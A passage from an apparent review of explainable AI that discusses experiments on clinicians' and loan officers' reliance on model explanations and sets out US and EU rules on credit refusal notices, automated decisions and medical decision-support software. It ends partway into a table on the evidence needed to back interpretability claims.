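Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and heatmaps did not help clinicians regain the lost accuracy. Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand what a heatmap shows before they can use it to spot a mistake. Few clinicians probably know that a network can estimate age from bones. The participants worked from written cases, so doctors who can examine the patient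 might catch more errors.

### Trust, reliance and warranted reliance

The clinicians relied on models that were not good enough to justify it. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as an attitude towards a model and reliance as the model's influence on what a person does. Reliance is appropriate if people follow the model when it is better than their own judgement and ignore it when it is worse.

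Suppose a fetus is 200 days old. A sonographer looks at the ultrasound image and estimates 180 days, the model predicts 195, and the sonographer changes the estimate to 192. A common measure of reliance is the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{model's prediction} - \text{first estimate}} = \frac{192-180}{195-180} = 0.8$$

This reliance was appropriate, because the model missed by 5 days and the sonographer's first estimate missed by 20. If the model had predicted 140 days and the sonographer had moved to 148, the weight of advice would again be 0.8, but the sonographer would have relied on a prediction that missed by 60 days. The sonographer might report the same level of trust on a questionnaire in both cases.

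Nicolson and colleagues judge reliance in hindsight, using the true age. But a sonographer who follows a model that is usually more accurate than they are acts sensibly, even when the model's estimate turns out to be worse.

In one experiment, ten clinicians estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's predictions, and finally with explanations as well. The explanations compared parts of each image with parts of images from the model's training data. The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with predictions and to 14.3 with explanations, but the second improvement could easily be due to chance. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better to copy its predictions. It is more surprising that they preferred their own judgement because they had not trained to estimate age by eye.

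On average, explanations made the clinicians slightly more confident but had no significant effect on trust, reliance or appropriate reliance. Individual responses varied widely. With explanations, one participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%.

A satisfaction survey measures only how people feel about the model. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians gave SHAP charts average ratings between 3.60 and 4.60. The researchers rightly decline to treat these ratings as evidence of clinical benefit. Clinicians interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* strongly supported SHAP, and many said it matched their experience, but one admitted not knowing what a SHAP value is. Such approval shows that the charts are plausible and easy to look at.

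In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. An AI suggestion shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors prescribed for the same patients without it. When the suggestion came with a list of the most important inputs, the shift was 85 ml an hour.

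In the sepsis experiment, doctors' ratings of the explanations did not correlate with how closely they followed the advice. But in the ultrasound study, clinicians who found explanations helpful tended to improve more. A survey might therefore sometimes identify who benefits, but confirming it requires measuring their decisions. Even the sepsis experiment measured only how much doctors relied on the advice, not whether their decisions improved, because doctors do not agree on the right doses.

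### Readable models and large mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people who can read a model's formula catch its mistakes. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model had either two inputs or eight, and only some participants could see its weights. The test apartments and nearly all the predictions were the same for everyone, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

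In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. They also reported slightly more confidence in their model than people with the eight-input black box did. But they followed its predictions no more closely, even though most people would have been more accurate if they had accepted them.

The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. The result held when the experiment was repeated with lower prices. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups' estimates differed from the model's by similar amounts.

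Seeing the readable formula probably made participants worse at correcting the model's mistakes because it gave them too much information. In a later experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula then corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In another, participants saw a message saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared.

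The participants were lay people judging apartments one at a time, so the result is weak evidence about how a specialist would do when spending a day auditing a formula. The doctors who spotted the asthma rule in the pneumonia project were examining the model itself, not using it to make decisions about patients. A readable model can be very useful for that kind of audit and still distract someone who uses it to decide individual cases.

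### Written reasons for a skin diagnosis

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of explanation in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They asked 623 members of the public whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Everyone saw an AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or reasons written by a language model. Each person judged 12 images, two of which the AI got wrong.

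| What people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Answer and heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Answer and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Answer and written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right did the most harm when it was wrong. People were following the AI more closely, without getting better at judging when to follow it. The written reasons did best on average because the AI was right ten times out of twelve. If it is right in a share $p$ of cases and people react in the same way, the average changes in accuracy are

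$$\text{written reasons: } 13.4p - 21.1(1-p) \qquad \text{answer only: } 8.6p - 14.6(1-p)$$

These are equal when $p$ is about 0.58. Below that, people would do better without the written reasons. A study can therefore make a persuasive explanation look good by including few wrong answers. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included no wrong answers, as its authors acknowledge, so its positive result can't show whether people would have spotted one.

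The differences between the average changes in the table could be due to chance. The extra harm from written reasons when the AI was wrong was only just statistically significant ($p = 0.035$), and the researchers made many comparisons.

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the skin condition in a photograph without a list of options. Without the AI, the physicians' first choice was right 11.5% of the time. Seeing the AI's answer raised this by 25.8 percentage points when it came without an explanation and by 17.7 points when it came with written reasons, though the difference between the two gains could also be due to chance.

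The physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose when the AI gave wrong answers. Their small drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of the resilience that Xu and colleagues infer. The comparison with medical students is better evidence. The students deferred to the AI more often on the same task, so expertise probably does offer some protection. Written reasons had one clear benefit for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely than it did without AI (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08). This could help them recognize when to ask for a second opinion.

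### Explanations that people can check

Heatmaps also added little in an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons, described in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*. AI predictions raised their accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. Other results are more favourable, including those from experts doing real job tasks in *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024).

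Fok and Weld's review of studies of people working with AI suggests a likely reason for the mixed results. According to *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), they found that explanations mostly failed to make people and AI perform better together than either did alone, unless the explanation helped people verify the answer. For example, a radiologist can check a written reason that mentions fluid at the base of the left lung by looking there, but a chart that gives blood pressure an attribution of 0.3 offers nothing comparable to check.

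*Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that written explanations led clinicians in a simulated task to rely far too much on the AI, but could help when combined with heatmaps. Explanations were most useful when they were correct for correct advice and incorrect for incorrect advice. A visibly bad explanation could then warn clinicians that the advice was wrong, which a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis would not do.

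An explanation might also change behaviour just by being there. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) describes a way to test for this. Fraud analysts reviewed transactions under seven conditions, including one where the explanations listed random inputs. If random lists help as much as real ones, the benefit can't come from what the real explanations contain.

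### Loan officers who override the model

Some of the most encouraging results come from lending. Tian Lu of Arizona State University describes a field experiment with loan officers in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The algorithm was already very accurate, so officers usually did best to accept its recommendation. Officers who could see the main reasons for the recommendation did not override it much more often, but their overrides were more likely to improve the decision. They did best when they overrode it because the reasons seemed inconsistent with each other. Together, the officers and the algorithm rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. Officers who overrode the algorithm too often made the results worse.

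Loan officers also need other information about borrowers to compare an explanation with. *1 + 1 > 2?* reports a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Human evaluators did not improve on the machine's decisions when they had only extensive information about borrowers or only explanations of the predictions. With both, they achieved a lower default rate than the machine alone, and gender gaps narrowed. The explanations seem to have prompted them to connect the highlighted inputs with facts the machine had not taken into account.

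Staff may not look at explanations. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked people to act as loan officers and decide on real $10,000 loans. When explanations showed that the AI penalized non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximizing recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They did this less when the explanations appeared to be purely financial, which suggests that they preferred not to know about the discrimination. A bank that rewards officers for repayment could therefore install an explanation tool that its officers choose not to use.

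Results from one task may not carry over to another. In *OpenHEXAI* (2024), people who had SHAP explanations for German credit data did better than either people or the AI alone. SHAP also produced the least over-reliance of the methods tested on that dataset, but the most on a second one. Users' existing beliefs can also affect how they use an explanation. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) describes a field experiment in which counselors saw SHAP explanations of an algorithm's assessments. It found evidence that people read such explanations as causal, which lets their existing beliefs influence the decision.

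None of these experiments involved flood forecasters. Forecasters learn within days whether a river flooded, while a loan officer may wait years for a default, so forecasters may learn sooner when to ignore a model. An experiment could give them records of real storms, including some that the model predicted badly, and compare the warnings they issue with and without explanations.

### Validation instead of explanation

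Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that current explanation methods offer false hope for decisions about individual patients. They say that a doctor has to interpret the explanation and tends to do so in the model's favour, an argument Oh also discusses. If a heatmap highlights a shadow on the lung, the doctor may assume that the network recognized pneumonia there and feel reassured without knowing whether the prediction is right. Ghassemi and colleagues would rather hospitals relied on thorough validation with data from the original hospital and from others.

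The philosopher Alex John London made a related argument in 2019 by comparing black-box models with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they were right to, because they had good evidence that it worked. London concludes that models used in medicine should be judged the same way, by evidence that they are accurate and reliable for their intended use.

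Comparing models to drugs sets a high standard for models. Modern drug trials measure what happens to patients who take the drug, while a typical validation study measures how well a model predicts outcomes in past records. The pneumonia models did well on past records but would have sent asthma patients home. An equivalent trial for a model would randomly assign some hospital wards to use it and compare their patients' outcomes with those in the other wards.

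A model's inputs can also change in ways that validation did not cover, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner or changes a treatment. This is a good reason to want some understanding of the model, but it doesn't show that an explanation beside each prediction will help. When researchers moved X-ray networks to new hospitals, heatmaps were no better than the networks' own confidence at identifying errors. Behavioural tests address the problem more directly, because developers can test conditions that have not occurred yet, as long as someone thinks of them.

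In a philosophical reply to Ghassemi and colleagues, Oh argues that human experts also look for confirmation of what they already think, yet nobody proposes ignoring everything they say. He asks only that an explanation be true within stated limits, which he calls bounded factivity. Even an explanation that exposes bad reasoning adds to knowledge by identifying a flaw in the model.

His main example is a study by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks to recognize type 2 diabetes in images of pancreas tissue. Research on the disease usually focuses on beta cells, which make insulin, but explanations of the best network highlighted other hormone-producing cells and nerve structures. The explanations also led the researchers to measure the distance between clusters of hormone-producing cells and fat cells, which was shorter in patients with diabetes after adjusting for age, sex and body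 mass index. This finding comes from the measurements, so it would hold even if the explanations had described the network badly. It shows an association, and the idea that fat cells affect the clusters remains a hypothesis.

Oh defends explanations only as tools for scientific discovery. Researchers can spend months testing an idea, but a doctor treating a patient can't, so Oh's argument is compatible with what Ghassemi and colleagues say about individual patients.

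### Where explanations have helped

Explanations have helped most when people could check them against other evidence. Researchers could test the saliency maps for the COVID-19 X-rays by covering the letters they highlighted. Klein and colleagues could check explanations by measuring tissue. The loan officers had the rest of each applicant's file, and their overrides improved decisions in a working business.

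For the same reason, explanations should help people contest decisions. A loan applicant who learns that a missed payment counted against them knows whether they missed it, and can ask the lender to correct the record if they didn't. This benefit is plausible, but none of the experiments here tested it by putting applicants in that position.

The evidence supports showing an accurate model's prediction to a doctor deciding about one patient, but not relying on the doctor to notice from a heatmap or a written reason that the prediction is wrong. A hospital that wants to guard against wrong predictions could ask doctors to record their own diagnosis before seeing the model's. In the skin study, a larger share of physicians deferred completely to the AI when they saw its answer and written reasons before making their own diagnosis, although the order made no significant difference to their final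 accuracy.

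## What the law asks of credit and medical models

Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to tell loan applicants why they were refused, which applicants need to know before they can contest the decision. European law gives a similar right to people assessed by a computer. Medical rules focus more on what the doctor can check. All these rules require lenders or developers to give certain information to certain people, but none bans black-box models.

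### The reasons a US lender must give

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, administered by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), sets out what lenders must do to comply. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. It can't just say that the applicant's score was too low or that the application fell short of its internal policies.

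The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons a lender gives to accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored. The lender can't omit any principal reason. If one was the age of the applicant's car, the notice must include it, even if its connection with repaying a loan is unclear. The rule therefore requires a faithful explanation, whether or not it is plausible.

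Lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice may give the reason as "length of residence", without adding that the applicant had lived there for too short a time. Lenders don't have to give a fixed number of reasons, though according to the commentary more than four are unlikely to help. An applicant can learn from such a notice which facts to check for errors, but not how the model works, how much each factor mattered or what would have led to approval.

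The commentary also covers lenders that combine a model with a loan officer's judgement. If the model's score alone leads to the refusal, the reasons given must come from the score. If the applicant passes the scoring stage and an officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed, so the officer can't send the applicant a list of the model's largest attributions. If the score is borderline and the officer refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's review.

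### The withdrawn circulars on complex algorithms

The CFPB once applied these rules explicitly to machine learning. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it told lenders that they must give specific reasons even if their algorithm is too complex for them to identify those reasons easily. In a footnote, it warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to check the approximation. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders that use AI may not pick reasons from the checklist on its sample forms when those reasons are not accurate or specific.

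The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its list *Withdrawn Guidance*. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency gave general reasons unrelated to algorithms. It now wants to issue guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, it is cutting back enforcement, and it sees no strong reason for anyone to have relied on documents that were never binding. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

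The Act and the regulation still require lenders to give specific reasons, with no exception for complex models. But lenders no longer have an official warning about post-hoc explanations, and the CFPB is less likely to act on a vague or inaccurate notice. Other federal agencies and the states can still enforce parts of consumer law.

According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, amendments to Regulation B that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed all references to disparate impact, the principle that a rule can be discriminatory because of its effects even if it looks neutral. The requirements for refusal notices remain. But if an accurate notice reveals that a model penalized an applicant for a factor that works as a proxy for race, the applicant now has less support in the regulation for challenging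 the decision.

The firm thinks it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's interpretation, but they may soon have to decide. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development association filed a lawsuit on 29 October.

### From a score to a refusal notice

Suppose a lender gives applicants points for five factors, adds them up and approves anyone with at least 170. One applicant gets 120, and the lender plans to give two reasons for the refusal. The commentary accepts two methods of choosing them: the lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average score of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average score of all applicants.

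| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants | Shortfall, just passed | Shortfall, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 15 | 37 | 40 | **22** | **25** |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 20 | 38 | 36 | **18** | 16 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 26 | 43 | 6 | **23** |
| Recent credit applications | 30 | 34 | 38 | 4 | 8 |
| Income | 35 | 36 | 41 | 1 | 6 |
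| Total | 120 | 171 | 198 | 51 | 78 |

The notice lists missed payments under both methods, but the first method adds debt-to-income ratio and the second adds length of credit history. The model, the applicant and the decision are the same, and the commentary allows both methods. Yet the applicant might try to pay off some debt after reading the first notice, or wait a few years after reading the second.

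Both methods amount to interventional SHAP, although they are decades older. In a model that adds up separate points, the SHAP value of factor $j$ is

$$\phi_j = s_j - \bar{s}_j$$

where $s_j$ is the applicant's points for that factor and $\bar{s}_j$ is the average in the reference group. The shortfall is the same number with the sign reversed. The two official methods differ only in their reference group.

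If the lender gave four reasons, the two notices would match, because both methods would leave out only income. Giving four reasons would not solve the problem for a model with hundreds of inputs, where even the good tools that Blattner and colleagues tested often disagreed.

The applicant can't learn from either notice how to get the loan. Raising the applicant's points for missed payments and debt-to-income ratio to the level of people who just passed would bring the total to 160. Raising the points for missed payments and credit history to the average for all applicants would bring it to 168, and the lender would refuse the applicant in both cases.

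The choice of method matters more when factors interact. The commentary describes its two methods as though each factor had its own score, but factors in boosted trees and neural networks don't have separate scores. Suppose a new model starts at 200 points for someone with a clean record. It subtracts 22 for missed payments, 18 for several recent credit applications, and 30 for having both a high debt-to-income ratio and a short credit history, but nothing for either of those last two alone. An applicant with all four problems gets 130 points.

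| Factor | Points lost according to SHAP | Points regained by fixing only this factor |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | **22** | 22 |
| Recent credit applications | **18** | 18 |
| High debt-to-income ratio | 15 | **30** |
| Short credit history | 15 | **30** |

With the clean record as its reference case, SHAP splits the 30 points equally between debt and credit history, so the top two reasons are missed payments and recent credit applications. A method that fixes one factor at a time gives debt and credit history instead, so the two notices share no reasons.

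The commentary allows any other method that produces results substantially similar to those of the two official methods. It doesn't explain how to judge similarity when neither official method, as written, applies to the model, so a lender could defend either notice.

A post-hoc explanation can satisfy Regulation B, but the lender has to know that it is faithful to the model. An adverse action notice can't list an input that the model never used or one that helped the applicant. Conditional SHAP might make the first error, and a tool that ignores the sign of an attribution might make the second. Because attributions can change when a lender retrains its model, the lender also has to explain the version that made the decision.

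### What bank supervisors expect

Refusal notices are meant for applicants, but bank supervisors also want banks to understand their own models. The main US document on this was a 2011 letter, SR 11-7, until the three federal banking agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

The new guidance describes "effective challenge", in which experts who are independent enough to be objective look for a model's weaknesses and have the authority to get them fixed. These reviewers need to know whether the model's design is sound, how well its outputs match real outcomes and where it is likely to fail. They can check the design by examining the theory behind the model. Where that is impractical, the guidance suggests alternatives such as interpretability measures or a comparison with other models. A bank could use SHAP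 in its review, or it could compare its boosted trees with a logistic regression instead.

The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. A language model that writes loan recommendations is therefore outside the guidance, but a bank that refuses a loan based on such a recommendation still has to give the applicant accurate reasons.

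The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. Its *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinds the OCC's 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models and says the agencies will request information on how banks use AI. In November, the advocacy group Better Markets criticized the OCC's AI framework for ignoring the fair-lending risks of algorithms that deny credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). Regulation B already forbids such denials, so the practical question is whether examiners will look for them.

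In *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio, Restoy and Yong suggest that supervisors could accept a model too complex to explain well if it performs better and the bank adds safeguards. For a model that helps to set how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could limit the loans it covers or set a minimum for the capital figure it produces. The paper has no legal force. SR 26-2 gives banks similar freedom to use complex models but lets each bank choose the safeguards.

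Colorado's amended AI law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require more than federal law does. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, 2026, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*).

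A complete list of data would let applicants find errors that they would miss with a notice that gives four reasons. They still wouldn't know which of several hundred items mattered, so they would also need the principal reasons that Regulation B requires.

### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, such as the refusal of an online loan application. People can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

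The case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her that it had given certain personal data equal weight, and sent her a score that showed very good credit, which didn't match the assessment.

The Vienna court's expert thought she should receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of data that led to the same value. To let her check this, the expert also wanted the agency to list other scores it had calculated with the same rule during the surrounding year. But the CJEU ruled that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. Even if its model is complicated, the agency must explain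 the procedure and principles it "actually applied" clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used and to contest the result.

Under the ruling, full disclosure of a model is not necessarily a legally adequate explanation. A lender that published all 300 trees of a boosted model would still fail the test, while a five-factor scorecard might pass because a person can follow it.

The CJEU also suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation that tells a person how far different data would have changed the result. For the first refused applicant, a lender could write, "With average points for missed payments, debt-to-income ratio and credit history, you would have scored 184 and we would have approved the loan." This is more useful to the applicant than either US notice. The lender can produce such a statement for a black box too, by running the model again with the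 changed data.

A post-hoc explanation can probably satisfy the GDPR if it describes the model that made the decision. A statement of how different data would have changed the decision is easier to trust than an attribution chart, because anyone with access to the model can repeat the calculation. But it covers only the changes that the lender chose to report. Changing a factor that is irrelevant or unlawful to consider might also have led to approval, and the lender would have little incentive to mention that.

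Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The CJEU ruled that a company that objects this way must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant can see. The ruling rejects the approach of an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk. The authority or court can also compare the explanation with the real calculation, which the applicant usually can't do.

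The right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, which leaves a large gap. A lender whose staff make a real decision about each application may not be covered. The CJEU narrowed this gap in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, which treats a credit agency's score as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, will add two duties that relate to explanations. Article 13 requires the developer of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organization using it, such as a bank or hospital, to interpret its output and use it properly. The developer must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limitations. The article doesn't prescribe an explanation method, so a developer could include attributions in this information, but an attribution chart without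 the instructions would not comply.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person affected by a decision ask the organization that made it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR, it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help a borrower whose application a loan officer rejected after looking at a model's score. It applies only where no other EU law already gives the same right.

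Neither duty helps borrowers yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems.

| System | Why it counts as high-risk | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| Model that assesses people's creditworthiness | The Act lists this use | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in a medical device that needs outside approval | EU product-safety law covers the device | 2 August 2028 |

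Article 86 uses the same definition of high-risk, so refused borrowers probably can't use it before December 2027 either. It covers only the uses that the Act lists, which include emergency patient triage but not medical devices in general. Under Article 86, a patient could therefore ask about a triage system's effect on their place in the queue, but not about a network that read their X-ray. The Act relies on the hospital to understand that network's output.

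### When a doctor can review the basis

In the United States, the question of who understands a medical model can determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it at all. The agency normally treats software that helps to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts software that meets four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

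1. The software doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from medical measuring equipment.
2. It works with medical information of the kind that clinicians use and discuss, such as a test result or a treatment guideline.
3. It makes recommendations to a health professional and doesn't replace that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

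The fourth condition includes most parts of a complete interpretability claim: who must understand (the health professional), what they must understand (the basis for the recommendation) and why (so that they can use their own judgement). But the law doesn't specify what evidence would show that professionals can do this.

The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's intended use, inputs, general method, underlying data and validation results. The software should show relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected values. The software's recommendations should rest on inputs the health professional can understand. It helps if the professional can see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching test results to a guideline.

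None of this requires a readable model, and under the guidance a developer can use machine learning and describe the method in summary. A SHAP chart might help to show what affected a recommendation, but it couldn't meet the condition alone, because it doesn't describe the training data or the validation.

Software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth condition, however good its explanation. The FDA reasons that clinicians in a hurry don't have time to review the basis for advice and are more likely to follow it uncritically. It does not intend to regulate software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart attack or stroke from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. If the same software predicted the risk for the next 24 hours, the FDA would treat it as a device.

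Another of its examples is close to the intensive-care model. Software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant can avoid regulation, but software that predicts death in hospital from nearly live measurements, to guide immediate treatment, can't. If Karim and colleagues' model were sold for immediate treatment decisions of this kind, its familiar inputs and SHAP charts would not exempt it. Networks that analyze chest X-rays fail the first condition, so providing heatmaps doesn't affect whether the networks count as devices.

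The FDA's January revision of its guidance on clinical decision support software still didn't settle which decisions count as urgent. It did move the limit on urgent uses from the third condition to the fourth, as the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes.

The exemption gives developers a commercial reason to claim that clinicians can review their software's advice, since exempt software doesn't need FDA clearance or approval. Yet the FDA says only that developers may need user testing "in some cases". That is a weak safeguard, since heatmaps did not stop the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment from following biased models. Written documentation might work better, but a developer would have to test that with clinicians too.

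The FDA evaluates whether software that does count as a device is safe and effective, and a black box can meet that standard. *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024) is a set of voluntary principles that the FDA wrote with the Canadian and British regulators. It encourages developers to tell users about a device's purpose, performance, development and limitations, and about its logic when that information is available.

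### Flood forecasting

Flood models don't appear to face any comparable rule. The existing duties protect someone who receives a decision or a professional who acts on a recommendation:

| Rule | Who has to understand | What they have to understand | Is a post-hoc explanation enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | The refused applicant | Which factors were the principal reasons | Yes, if it is faithful |
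| SR 26-2 (not enforceable) | The bank's reviewers | Whether the model is sound, and its limits | It is one option |
| GDPR | The person assessed | How the lender used their data, well enough to contest the result | Probably, if it is faithful and clear |
| AI Act, Article 13 (from 2027 or 2028) | The bank or hospital | What the output means and how to use it | Only with the required instructions |
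| AI Act, Article 86 (probably from 2027) | The person affected | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably, with an account of the AI's role |
| FDA exemption | The health professional | The basis for the recommendation | No, it also needs data and validation results |

A flood forecast covers everyone along a river and usually contains no personal data, so rules about individual decisions don't apply to it. River forecasts aren't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, though the list does cover safety components in the water supply, which might include software that controls a drinking-water reservoir. Even then, nobody would have a right to an explanation under Article 86, because that article excludes critical infrastructure.

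A household whose home floods after a model predicted a normal river level therefore has no right under these rules to an explanation of the prediction. A flood agency that wants an explanation has to make it a condition of buying or using the model.

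## What reviewers and regulators should demand

Even where no law requires an explanation, a journal can require authors to show that their model is interpretable before they call it that. Most published checklists for machine learning papers barely mention interpretability, and those that cover it often accept weak evidence.

### What existing checklists ask

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists what papers should report about models that predict a patient's diagnosis or outcome. None of its 27 items concerns interpretability, though a few help indirectly. Authors must name the model's "intended users" and give "details of the full prediction model" so that other people can run it. They must also report the treatments patients received and how the analysis handled them, which might have prompted someone to question the low death rate among pneumonia patients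 with asthma. But a paper can satisfy every item and still call its model interpretable based on an untested SHAP chart. Collins and colleagues warn that their checklist covers reporting and does not measure quality.

*Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) devotes one of its 44 items to explainability. Authors who used an explanation method must describe it, give its settings and report "how these methods were validated in the current study." This is a good requirement, but it has two gaps. The item starts with "If applied", so authors who call a network interpretable by design, without using any explanation method, have nothing to report. The item also doesn't define "validated", a word the checklist discourages elsewhere as ambiguous, so a radiologist's opinion that the heatmaps fall on the lungs might count.

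*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a 32-item checklist for machine learning in any science, including hydrology. Its guidance mentions interpretability in passing under a few items, but only the guidance on "Justification for the choice of model types implemented" treats it as something a model may need, in this case for high-stakes clinical decisions. The bigger gap is that no item requires a test of a model's explanation. The checklist covers research that uses a model's *performance* as evidence for a scientific claim, but a hydrologist who presents a SHAP ranking as evidence about rivers is relying on the explanation.

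Moshkovitz and colleagues ask for the most testing. Their checklist calls for a precise definition, claims that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness, a concrete use, and an evaluation with users in the intended setting. They warn against treating a picture as validation and against vague claims such as "helps trust". They wrote the checklist for explainability researchers and concede that perhaps no single paper will meet all five points. The checklist doesn't require authors to state whether a claim is about the model or about the world.

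In *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025) offer 14 items for explanations in medicine, a list they describe as provisional. They think the TRIPOD+AI and CLAIM checklists don't cover explainability well enough. They recommend retraining the model from different random starting values to see how much the explanations vary, and they ask authors to discuss whether the method can capture causes. But much of the checklist rewards plausibility. Clinicians rate how relevant, coherent and actionable an explanation is, and "correctness" means agreement with a known answer, such as the diseased area of a scan. A faithful explanation of the pneumonia model would have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk. Doctors would probably have rated that explanation incoherent, even though they needed to see it.

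### The least evidence for each claim

The table below gives a modest claim for each of the six usual meanings of "interpretable", with the minimum evidence needed to support it. The last column separates what published authors recommend from what we infer from their results.

| Basis of the claim | What the author may claim | Least evidence needed | Result that would refute it | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
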